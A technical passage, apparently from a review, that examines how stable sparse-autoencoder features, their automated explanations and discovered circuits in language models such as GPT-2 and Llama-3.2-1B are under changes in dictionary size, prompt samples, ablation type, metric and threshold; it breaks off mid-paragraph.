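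The dictionary of 1,536 features contained 657 with no close match in the dictionary of 768. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these new features responded to "make sure", and even the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Features with a match can still change with dictionary size. Some split, as when a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, becomes separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Others merge. If the data contain three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can represent all nine combinations, using "blue" and "square" together for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own, so that only one is active at a time. Pressure towards sparsity favours the larger dictionary, even though it adds no information.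 Like the diagonal A + B in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, the "blue square" vector can narrowly count as a match for both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the vectors of the dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each vector from about 4 of its 2,304 meta-features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary small dictionary.

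The breakdown explained only 55% of the variation in the vectors, so much of a large dictionary's content is not a simple combination of these parts. A meta-SAE of a different size might also divide the Einstein feature differently. The experiment shows that many features can be broken down further, but it does not identify a final set of parts.

Most of these differences between sizes do not come from chance in training, since autoencoders of the same size had matches for 94% of their features. A larger dictionary describes the same activations at another level of detail, so low overlap between sizes does not mean that either dictionary is wrong. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

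### Explanations of the same feature

Even when the feature stays the same, its automatic explanation and the score of that explanation can change. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied this on autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. One language model explained each feature, and a second scored the explanation in four ways:

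- **Simulation** is the correlation between the predicted and the actual strength of the feature.
- **Detection** measures whether the explanation identifies the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** measures whether it identifies the right words within a text.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature is strongest on texts that express the concept described.

They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model writing the explanation, and the wording. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

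ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the setting changes. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. The estimate can fall slightly below zero when features differ no more from each other than from themselves. For Pythia-160M, the values were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
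|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection (4) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples (5) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model (2) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and purity scores were almost useless for telling features apart because they varied so much with the random draw of texts, which should not matter. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical explanations but simulation scores from −0.18 to 0.73, so the texts used for scoring must have caused most of the difference. Score changes between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature for programming code may really be hard to recognise in Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text.

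Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each of these four choices and how much from the autoencoder's architecture. On Pythia-160M, architecture accounted for at most 2%. On Apertus-8B, it accounted for 15% for detection and at most 3% for the other scores. The draw alone accounted for 50% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia-160M according to their detailed table, or 59% according to their main text. If two papers use different pipelines, a difference between their scores is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is easier to interpret.

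The consequences are more serious for single features than for large groups. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as little as two random sets of 10 features out of 250, which would share 0.4 features on average. A researcher who inspects only the top ten would study a largely different set after each draw. The contrast between stable and unstable features in GPT-2 is more reliable because it averages detection scores over many features, so random errors mostly cancel out.

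Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check in which researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws, then calculate the ICC and the overlap between the top features. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice the chance level. They also recommend that papers report the text collection, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

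The study used one scoring model, one layer per network and at most 267 features per test. Detection scores used about ten activating and ten other texts per feature, so larger test sets might remove some of the variation. The scoring model also wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are.

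## Rediscovering a circuit from resampled inputs

Circuits found by EAP and its variants vary with the choice of prompts, not with starting weights as dictionaries do. A researcher studying indirect object identification (IOI) uses a small sample of the suitable sentences, and a different sample might have led to a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem, like estimating a population average from a survey.

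### From effects on single prompts to a circuit

For one clean prompt x and its corrupted version x′, the effect of an edge e is the change in the metric when that edge alone carries its corrupted activation:

S(e, x, x′) = metric with e patched − metric on the clean run

This number involves no uncertainty, because the researcher can compute it exactly by running the network. But a circuit is supposed to explain a behaviour in general, so the target is the average effect over all the prompts that express the behaviour:

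μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′) over all such prompts

Researchers cannot run every possible input, so they average each edge's score over a sample. They then apply a selection rule to decide which edges to keep. For example, they might keep the 200 edges with the largest average scores.

The sample average is reliable only if the effect does not vary too much between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by computing the exact effect of every edge, which takes two passes per edge, or about 65,000 passes per prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean for the exact effects, but often exceeded the mean for EAP's approximate scores. An edge's importance therefore differs between prompts, and the approximation adds further noise relative to the size of the score.

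Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.11, and a researcher measures each independently on 100 prompts. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.05, about half the mean, each average has a standard error of 0.05/√100, or 0.005, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.007. The weaker edge then ranks higher in about 8% of samples. If the standard deviation is 0.10, about as large as the mean, the weaker edge ranks higher in 24% of samples, and two researchers with separate samples disagree about the order 36% of the time.

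In practice, researchers score all the edges on the same prompts. This makes swaps rarer if the two effects tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the chance of a swap falls from 24% to 16%.

A change in the ranking of edges alters the circuit only if an edge crosses the cut-off. Suppose a circuit is limited to 20 edges. If 15 edges always rank high enough and the last 5 come from a group of 10 with nearly equal scores, two runs will share about 17.5 edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.78. If only 5 edges always rank high enough and the other 15 come from a group of 30, the index falls to about 0.45. Because the edges that change places have almost the same effect, the two circuits can look very different even though the underlying scores have hardly moved.

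Pruning can make the difference larger. Many methods delete any edge that no longer connects to the rest of the circuit. If a component's only outgoing edge falls just below the cut-off, all the edges into that component disappear too.

### How much circuits change with the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three networks, GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the latter. They resampled the original prompts with the bootstrap, generated fresh datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits:

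| Task | Network | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
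| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages cover different sets of tasks because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Across the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse.

The perfect score for GPT-2 small comes from a circuit with a single edge. Two single-edge circuits are either identical or completely different, and here the method selected the same edge every time. However, another version of EAP-IG returned a 21-edge circuit that does not contain this edge, so the edge is not the only candidate despite its stability.

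It is surprising that the bootstrap scores lowest, because it reuses the same prompts and one might expect its circuits to agree more than those from entirely new datasets. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, but this does not explain the gap, because its average varies about as much as that of a fresh sample of the same size.

The more likely statistical cause is that rankings behave differently from averages under resampling. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the standard bootstrap can misstate how much a ranking varies when some of the values are close together. Bootstrap values vary around the observed averages, which already contain the noise of the original sample. If that noise has raised a clearly weaker edge to about the level of a stronger one, the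 order of the two can easily change from one bootstrap sample to the next.

This can distort the result in either direction. When two edges are tied, two fresh samples rank them in different orders half the time, but two bootstrap samples do so only a third of the time. When the true difference is twice its standard error, the orders differ about 4% of the time for fresh samples and 11% for bootstrap samples. The bootstrap therefore exaggerates instability if most edges are moderately far from the cut-off. Hall and Miller find that it still gets the order of magnitude right in problems with many items to rank, such as thousands of genes measured in a few dozen people. Ranking 32,491 edges on a few hundred prompts is a similar problem.

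The datasets may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with resampling. For IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits give a different answer from the full network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. A single circuit found on the original dataset, without resampling, has an error of 65%. The high error must therefore come from the original dataset or the way the circuit was fitted to it, and the same cause might lower the agreement. It cannot fully explain the lower agreement, because on the other two tasks the errors are similar and the bootstrap still gives lower agreement. Paraphrases presumably keep the names and years of the original prompts, so they leave some of the sampling noise unchanged.

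Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Only the single-edge circuit reaches it under the bootstrap, while four of the eight combinations reach it with fresh datasets. The threshold is also much harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits of 7 edges differ in one edge, their index is 0.75 and they fall short, whereas two circuits of 200 edges can differ in 22 edges and still meet it.

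High agreement does not guarantee a good circuit either. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues used no corrupted prompts and instead added random noise to the vectors that represent the words of the clean prompt, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Stronger noise generally led to higher error and lower agreement, but above 0.5 the circuits became more stable while reproducing the network's behaviour poorly, so choosing the amplitude by agreement alone could have produced a poor circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend an amplitude of about 0.2 as a stress test for this network, because it exposes unstable circuits while the error is still low.

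### What more prompts can settle

Sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows. In the example of the two edges with a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance of a swap falls from 24% with 100 prompts to 8% with 400 and about 1% with 1,000. A researcher can therefore test for sampling noise by repeating the discovery on larger and larger samples. If sampling noise is the only problem, the Jaccard index will approach 1.

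Using more prompts does not remove non-identifiability. Suppose two edges in a network do the same job equally well, and the circuit has room for only one. Their average effects are exactly equal, so each is equally likely to be chosen however many prompts the researcher uses. The Jaccard index therefore levels off below 1.

However, an index of 1 does not rule out non-identifiability. If the average effects of the two edges differ even slightly, every run on a large enough sample will select the same one. The circuit with the other edge would reproduce the behaviour just as well, but no run would find it.

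Adding prompts also does not correct errors that the scoring method makes on every prompt. If EAP systematically underestimates an edge's effect, a larger sample makes the score less variable, but it remains too low.

The Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small cluster around several values. In their preprint, Méloux and colleagues suggest that discovery may be switching between a few distinct circuits, as non-identifiability would predict. But a single near-tie at the cut-off could produce the same pattern, especially if pruning then adds or removes a whole chain of edges. Larger samples could distinguish these explanations unless the tie is exact.

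### A more accurate way to score edges

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to reduce sampling variation by improving the scores. Their method is **conductance-based edge attribution patching** (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and measures the gradient of the metric at each step. The methods differ in how they combine these gradients. For an activation a with gradient gₖ at step k of K, the scores are:

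EAP-IG: (a at the end − a at the start) × average of gₖ

CEAP: sum over k of gₖ × (change in a during step k)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved at that step. A case from Wu and colleagues' proof shows how this can go wrong. An activation rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, for a total of 5/3. The output follows it one for one during the first and last stages, but does not respond at all in the middle. The activation has therefore changed the output by 2/3. CEAP gives exactly this score:

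1 × 1/3 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3

The average gradient is also 2/3, so EAP-IG's score is 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11. Both methods give a score of 1 to a second activation that changes the output by 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two activations in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each edge. Real networks don't meet this condition, although each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. The theorem covers the accuracy of the ranking but not its stability, so only an experiment can show whether CEAP reduces variation.

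For each task, Wu and colleagues started with about 10,000 prompts and drew four samples of 1,000, without repeats within a sample. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each sample and compared each method's four circuits in all six pairs. They tested circuits of many sizes on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits agreed with each other as much as EAP-IG's or more. Drawing small samples from a large pool also avoids some of the bootstrap's problems with rankings, since Hall and Miller show that resamples much smaller than the original dataset can give consistent results where full-sized ones do not. But the six pairs come from only four circuits per setting, so each comparison uses little data.

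A method could score perfectly on this test by returning the same circuit regardless of the task, so Wu and colleagues also checked faithfulness. Although CEAP's circuits agreed better between samples, they were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG, with no consistent advantage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how edges are scored and how circuits are tested. The scores are based on how activations change when the whole network moves from one prompt to the other, but a faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values, which changes how the remaining activations move.

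### Templates that use different circuits

Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" for subject-verb agreement, and average the scores over several templates. To test whether this averaging is justified, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M used different circuits for different templates in every task tested.

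The dependence on templates is not specific to CEAP or to the choice of corrupted prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace circuits in a single pass without corrupted prompts, by looking for the signals that make each attention head attend to a particular word. Their IOI circuits also fall into clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depend mainly on the order of the two names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"), while in Pythia they depend on smaller changes in wording.

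Pooling such templates creates variation even if every edge has a constant effect within each template. Suppose edge A has an effect of 0.20 on one template and none on another, while edge B has no effect on the first and 0.22 on the second. In an equal mixture, their averages are 0.10 and 0.11, as in the earlier example, and edge A's standard deviation is 0.10, as large as its mean. If a researcher draws 100 prompts at random from the mixture, edge A has the higher average whenever at least 53 prompts use the first template, which happens 31% of the time.

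Drawing exactly 50 prompts from each template would eliminate these swaps. The resulting circuit would still mix the circuits for the two templates and include edges that do nothing on half of the prompts. A researcher who chose a 60/40 mixture would reliably rank the edges in the opposite order. Some of the apparent noise in a pooled dataset is therefore a consistent difference between kinds of prompt, which finding a separate circuit for each template would reveal.

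A circuit from one template can fail badly on another. Wu and colleagues compared the circuits for two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, for a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full network gives the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, while the first prompt's circuit gives the wrong form 22 points more than the correct one. The second prompt's circuit transfers fairly well to the first prompt, where it favors the correct form by 26 points, compared with 35 for the full network. Wu and colleagues chose this pair to show that such failures can happen, so it does not indicate how common they are.

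Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with the average index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. A mild rewording also changes less than a switch to another sentence structure. The index also depends on whether it compares components or the edges between them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes circuits that two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, use to rate text. After paraphrasing, the index for components stayed above 0.45 in every test, even where specific edges changed. Franco and colleagues found that IOI in different languages uses many of the same components but often different signals between them. A network may therefore connect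 the same components differently, which a comparison of components alone would miss.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can take countless forms. They consider defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make circuits more stable, but partly by definition, since researchers would exclude any prompt that used a different circuit. Such a circuit could still support useful predictions if a property independent of the circuit, such as word order, determined which prompts belonged to the set.

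Faithfulness scores for single prompts can be extreme when the full network barely responds, because faithfulness is a ratio to the full network's response. If the full network's metric changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21 instead of the ideal 1, although the gap is only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found that this caused most of the worst scores. They recommend summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives such prompts little weight.

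### Stable circuits that fail in isolation

Some software now includes rerunning a method on new prompts as a standard function. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library whose six tests include stability. They ran EAP-IG on six language models and two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, and repeated each discovery with three random samples of prompts. The mean Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92 in all 12 combinations of model and task.

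These figures look much better than those of Méloux and colleagues, but the circuits consist of components instead of edges and contain 70% of the network's components. Two random selections of that size would already have an index of about 0.54. Overlap among the omitted components is more informative. For Greater-Than on Llama-3.2-1B, each circuit omits 157 of 528 components, and an index of 0.80 means that two runs omit about 116 of the same ones. The index for the omitted components is therefore about 0.59, compared with 0.18 by chance. The runs agree far more than chance, but the choice of what to exclude is less stable than the 0.80 suggests.

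Seth and colleagues also tested whether the circuits work alone by setting every component outside them to zero. Scores on the usual faithfulness scale ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 across the 12 combinations of model and task. Each combination was tested on only one sample of prompts, so this range does not show how much the score varies between reruns. Similarly stable circuits can still differ greatly in faithfulness. The IOI circuits for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B have stabilities of 0.80 and 0.81, but score 0.70 and 0.24 in isolation.

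Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between stability and the isolation score is about 0.5. More stable circuits tended to work better alone, but with only 12 points the relationship could be due to chance. The isolation score also depends on the type of ablation. When Seth and colleagues gave the excluded components their corrupted activations instead of zeros, every circuit scored at least 0.91.

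Seth and colleagues interpret high stability as a sign that a circuit reflects persistent structure in the model and not sampling noise. Their results are better evidence against sampling noise than for persistent structure, because a consistent bias in the method would also survive resampling. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared EAP-IG with contextual decomposition, a method that tracks which part of each activation is relevant to the answer. Of EAP-IG's 15 highest-ranked components, 9 are among the 15 attention heads of the hand-built circuit. Contextual decomposition's top 15 include none of those heads and are mostly MLP blocks, yet its circuit scores 1.00 in isolation, compared with 0.70 for EAP-IG. Rerunning either method alone on new prompts could not have revealed this disagreement.

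## Changing the ablation, the metric and the threshold

Researchers must choose what replaces an ablated activation, how to measure the damage and how much damage to tolerate. Rerunning a method on new prompts leaves these choices fixed. Published studies differ on all three, and the choices can change both the circuit and its score.

### What each ablation removes

Suppose an attention head helps GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI), where the network has to pick the right one of two names. The head's output on a prompt x has two parts:

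output on x = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over many IOI prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to this prompt. For example, μ might carry the information that a name comes next, and δ(x) the information about which name. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance. The split also helps to describe the other common types:

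| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | What the network loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ and δ(x) |
| Mean | μ | δ(x) |
| Resample | μ + δ(x′), the output on another prompt x′ | δ(x), but it gains information about x′ |
| Noise | The output after the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the prompt's words | An amount that depends on the strength of the noise |

If a head's output is the same on every IOI prompt, δ(x) = 0, so mean and resample ablation change nothing. Zero ablation might still stop the network from producing a name at all. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the network depends on any part of the head's output, while mean ablation tests only for dependence on the part that varies between prompts.

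Resample ablation can do more damage than mean ablation because it supplies false information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from Pythia-2.8B, which can recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The model's accuracy was about one third, the same as guessing, when they replaced all the activations with averages, and zero when they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport.

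The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two by ablating the 1% of units most relevant to a grammatical rule. In five of the seven models, average activations were close to zero, and the performance drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.54. Much circuit research uses GPT-2, so the literature may exaggerate how much the choice matters in other models.

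Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found little difference between zero and mean ablation on five newer models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They removed circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks and measured the loss of accuracy on six tasks. The losses under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. However, they ablated the same circuits in both cases, so the result does not show that searches with different ablations would find the same circuit.

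### Six choices and one published circuit

The value of the replacement is only one of six choices that, according to Miller and colleagues, define an ablation:

- the level of detail, such as whole attention heads, single neurons or features
- whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single edge or an entire path from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every word of the prompt or only at certain positions
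- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the hand-built IOI circuit to find out how much this matters. They measured the percentage of the full network's logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. The original researchers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at specific word positions.

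With the circuit held fixed, ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating edges at specific positions raised the median well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full network does. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit favors the wrong name.

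The original researchers specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. In this test, the circuit scores far above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that if the researchers had seen such scores, they might have included different edges and so described a different algorithm.

The score also increased with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and it was higher for one order of the names than for the other. With all settings fixed, scores for single prompts still varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the network on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

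### Two correct circuits for one program

Nobody knows which of these tests is closest to the truth for a trained network, so Miller and colleagues used two small transformers compiled with Tracr, which turns a known program into a network's weights. One program reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

In this network, the program uses one edge from the input to an attention head only to read each letter's position. Because positions are the same in every sequence, replacing the edge's activation with its value on another sequence does not change the output, and by this test the edge does not belong in the circuit. Replacing the activation with zero removes the position information and makes the program fail, so zero ablation puts the edge in the circuit.

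Conmy and colleagues had earlier used the two programs to test three discovery methods, including ACDC. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the right answer but ran the methods with resample ablation. ACDC scored 0.68 and 0.20, where 1 means perfect recovery. When Miller and colleagues instead took the edges needed under resample ablation as the right answer, and made all three methods score edges, every method recovered both circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues also report that ACDC recovers the zero-ablation circuit when run with zero ablation.

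The apparent failure came from comparing circuits for two different definitions of the task. Researchers have to choose whether the task includes finding the positions, because the network's weights don't determine this. IOI requires a similar choice. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior as given.

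Two circuits found with different ablations can therefore both be correct, and a method that returned the same circuit under both would sometimes be wrong. But the Tracr networks are a simple case in which a single known edge explains the difference. In a trained network, two circuits may differ in hundreds of edges, and the researcher would need to show that these differences arise because the two ablations test different things.

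### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the choice of replacement value less arbitrary by asking how well the network could do the task without any information from the component. They distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information the network needed, and only this damage reflects the component's importance. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads later components, either because it suggests a different prompt or because it conflicts with the rest of the activations.

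Their method replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of loss(network with the component set to a, full network)

The loss measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the original ones. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they cannot do less damage than a*, the constant that minimizes this loss. For the typical component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt. Li and Janson conclude that most of the damage under the older methods is spoofing.

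The choice of ablation also affects which circuits score well. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation and 32% less than the best with matched corrupted prompts. Under optimal ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit was fairly close to the best circuit of its size, which had 29% less loss. Under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the hand-built one had about 85% less loss than it did.

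The other ablation methods are still valid alongside optimal ablation because they are suited to different questions. Optimal ablation trains its constants on the task, so they can preserve whatever is common to all the prompts, such as the tendency to predict a name. A researcher who wanted the circuit to include that mechanism would need another method. Optimal ablation is also difficult to combine with ACDC or EAP, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing and would have to be recomputed for every candidate circuit.

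### The metric and the threshold

ACDC deletes an edge if doing so increases the circuit's distance from the full network by less than a threshold τ:

D(circuit without the edge) − D(current circuit) < τ

By default, D is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full network give to every possible next word. Conmy and colleagues also tried other metrics and zero ablation, and measured how well ACDC recovered hand-built circuits over a range of thresholds. A score of 1 is perfect, and a random ordering of edges would score about 0.5:

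| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

On IOI, changing either the ablation or the metric lowered a fairly good score to near chance. On Greater-Than, only changing the metric did so, while ablating with zeros lowered the score to 0.70. The hand-built circuits also depend on the ablation and metric their makers chose, so ACDC may score low partly because it was run with different ones.

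The metric affects the IOI results partly because some attention heads reduce the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. A search for circuits with a high logit difference will always delete these heads. The KL divergence counts a change in either direction as damage, but even then ACDC recovered these heads only when τ was very small.

In EAP, the threshold controls only the size of the circuit. EAP ranks the edges once and keeps the top k, so its 100-edge circuit always lies inside its 200-edge circuit. These two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.5, even though they come from the same ranking. In ACDC, each deletion changes the effect of later ones, so a new threshold can replace edges as well as add or remove them.

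Suppose two edges, A and B, can partly replace each other. The KL divergence is 0 with both edges, 0.02 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 1 with neither. ACDC tests A first. With τ = 0.05, it keeps A, because deleting A would raise the divergence by 0.1. It then deletes B, which raises the divergence by only 0.02, leaving A as the circuit. With τ = 0.2, ACDC deletes A. It then keeps B, because deleting B as well would raise the divergence by another 0.9, and the circuit is B. Changing only the threshold therefore produces two circuits of the same size with no edges in common.

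In the compiled programs, any positive threshold τ works with zero ablation, presumably because each edge carries either essential information or none. Trained networks have many edges of intermediate importance, and there is no principled reason to prefer one value of τ over another.

### Seven settings on one network

Méloux and colleagues tested seven settings of EAP and its variants on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They kept the prompts fixed and changed how the method estimates each edge's effect, whether it combines effects across prompts by sum or median, and what replaces the ablated activations. Each cell gives the number of edges in the circuit, followed by its Jaccard index with the "median circuit", the most central of the seven:

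| Estimator | Combined by | Replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23; 0.42 | 3; 0.29 | 18; 0.54 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17; 0.10 | 12; 0.13 | 24; 0.53 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10; 0.09 | 6; 1.00 | 21; 0.84 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Mean | 28; 1.00 | 7; 0.18 | 24; 0.96 |
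| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Mean for each word position | 33; 0.30 | 6; 1.00 | 22; 0.81 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16; 0.57 | 7; 0.18 | 25; 1.00 |
| Average of clean and corrupted gradients | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16; 0.42 | 9; 0.07 | 16; 0.58 |

Some of these differences are only in size. On Greater-Than, the 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.57 lies entirely inside the 28-edge median circuit. The 10-edge circuit differs in which edges it contains, since only 3 of its edges are in the median circuit. It would have scored 0.36 if all 10 were.

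The effect of a setting also depends on the task. On IOI, switching from sum to median with the other settings fixed left only 2 edges in common between circuits of 7 and 6 edges. On subject-verb agreement, the same switch removed only 4 of 25 edges. On GPT-2 small, three of the seven settings returned the same 20-edge IOI circuit.

Two settings produced exactly the same IOI circuit on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but the circuit differed from the full network on 69% of prompts when tested under one setting and 82% under the other. This gap must come from the test, presumably because the two settings use different replacement values to ablate the rest of the network. Miller and colleagues found the same problem with the hand-built circuit.

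Most of these circuits explain the network poorly. On IOI and subject-verb agreement, all of them depart from the full network on at least 69% of prompts. The five settings that use corrupted prompts all have 20% error on Greater-Than and 69% on IOI, even though their circuits share few edges. This could happen if circuits of 3 to 23 edges hardly affect the output of such a large network. Disagreement between such poor circuits is weaker evidence against the method than disagreement between accurate ones would be.

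Li and Subramani found a similar dependence on the estimator with larger circuits, on five models and six tasks. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different rule for passing the gradient back through the network. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23 between their components. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the method affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG tends to select the same MLP blocks for every task, and in the two Gemma 2 models such blocks made up over 93% of its circuits. This overlap is a form of stability across tasks, but it does little to explain how the network performs any one task.

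### Thousands of combinations

These experiments change only a few settings at a time, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varies seven in combination. Its motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool with different but defensible settings would file compatible accounts.

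The study covers only GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation and registered the analysis plan before the main run. The plan had seven discovery objectives, seven types of ablation, four sources of corrupted prompts, four evaluation metrics, three thresholds, two prompt wordings and five seeds for sampling prompts. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

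The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs were above 0.8. Much of this low overlap comes from differences in size, because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their index could not exceed 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

Mahale's main measure avoids comparing edges. A fixed program turns each circuit into a short statement about the system, which names the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements:

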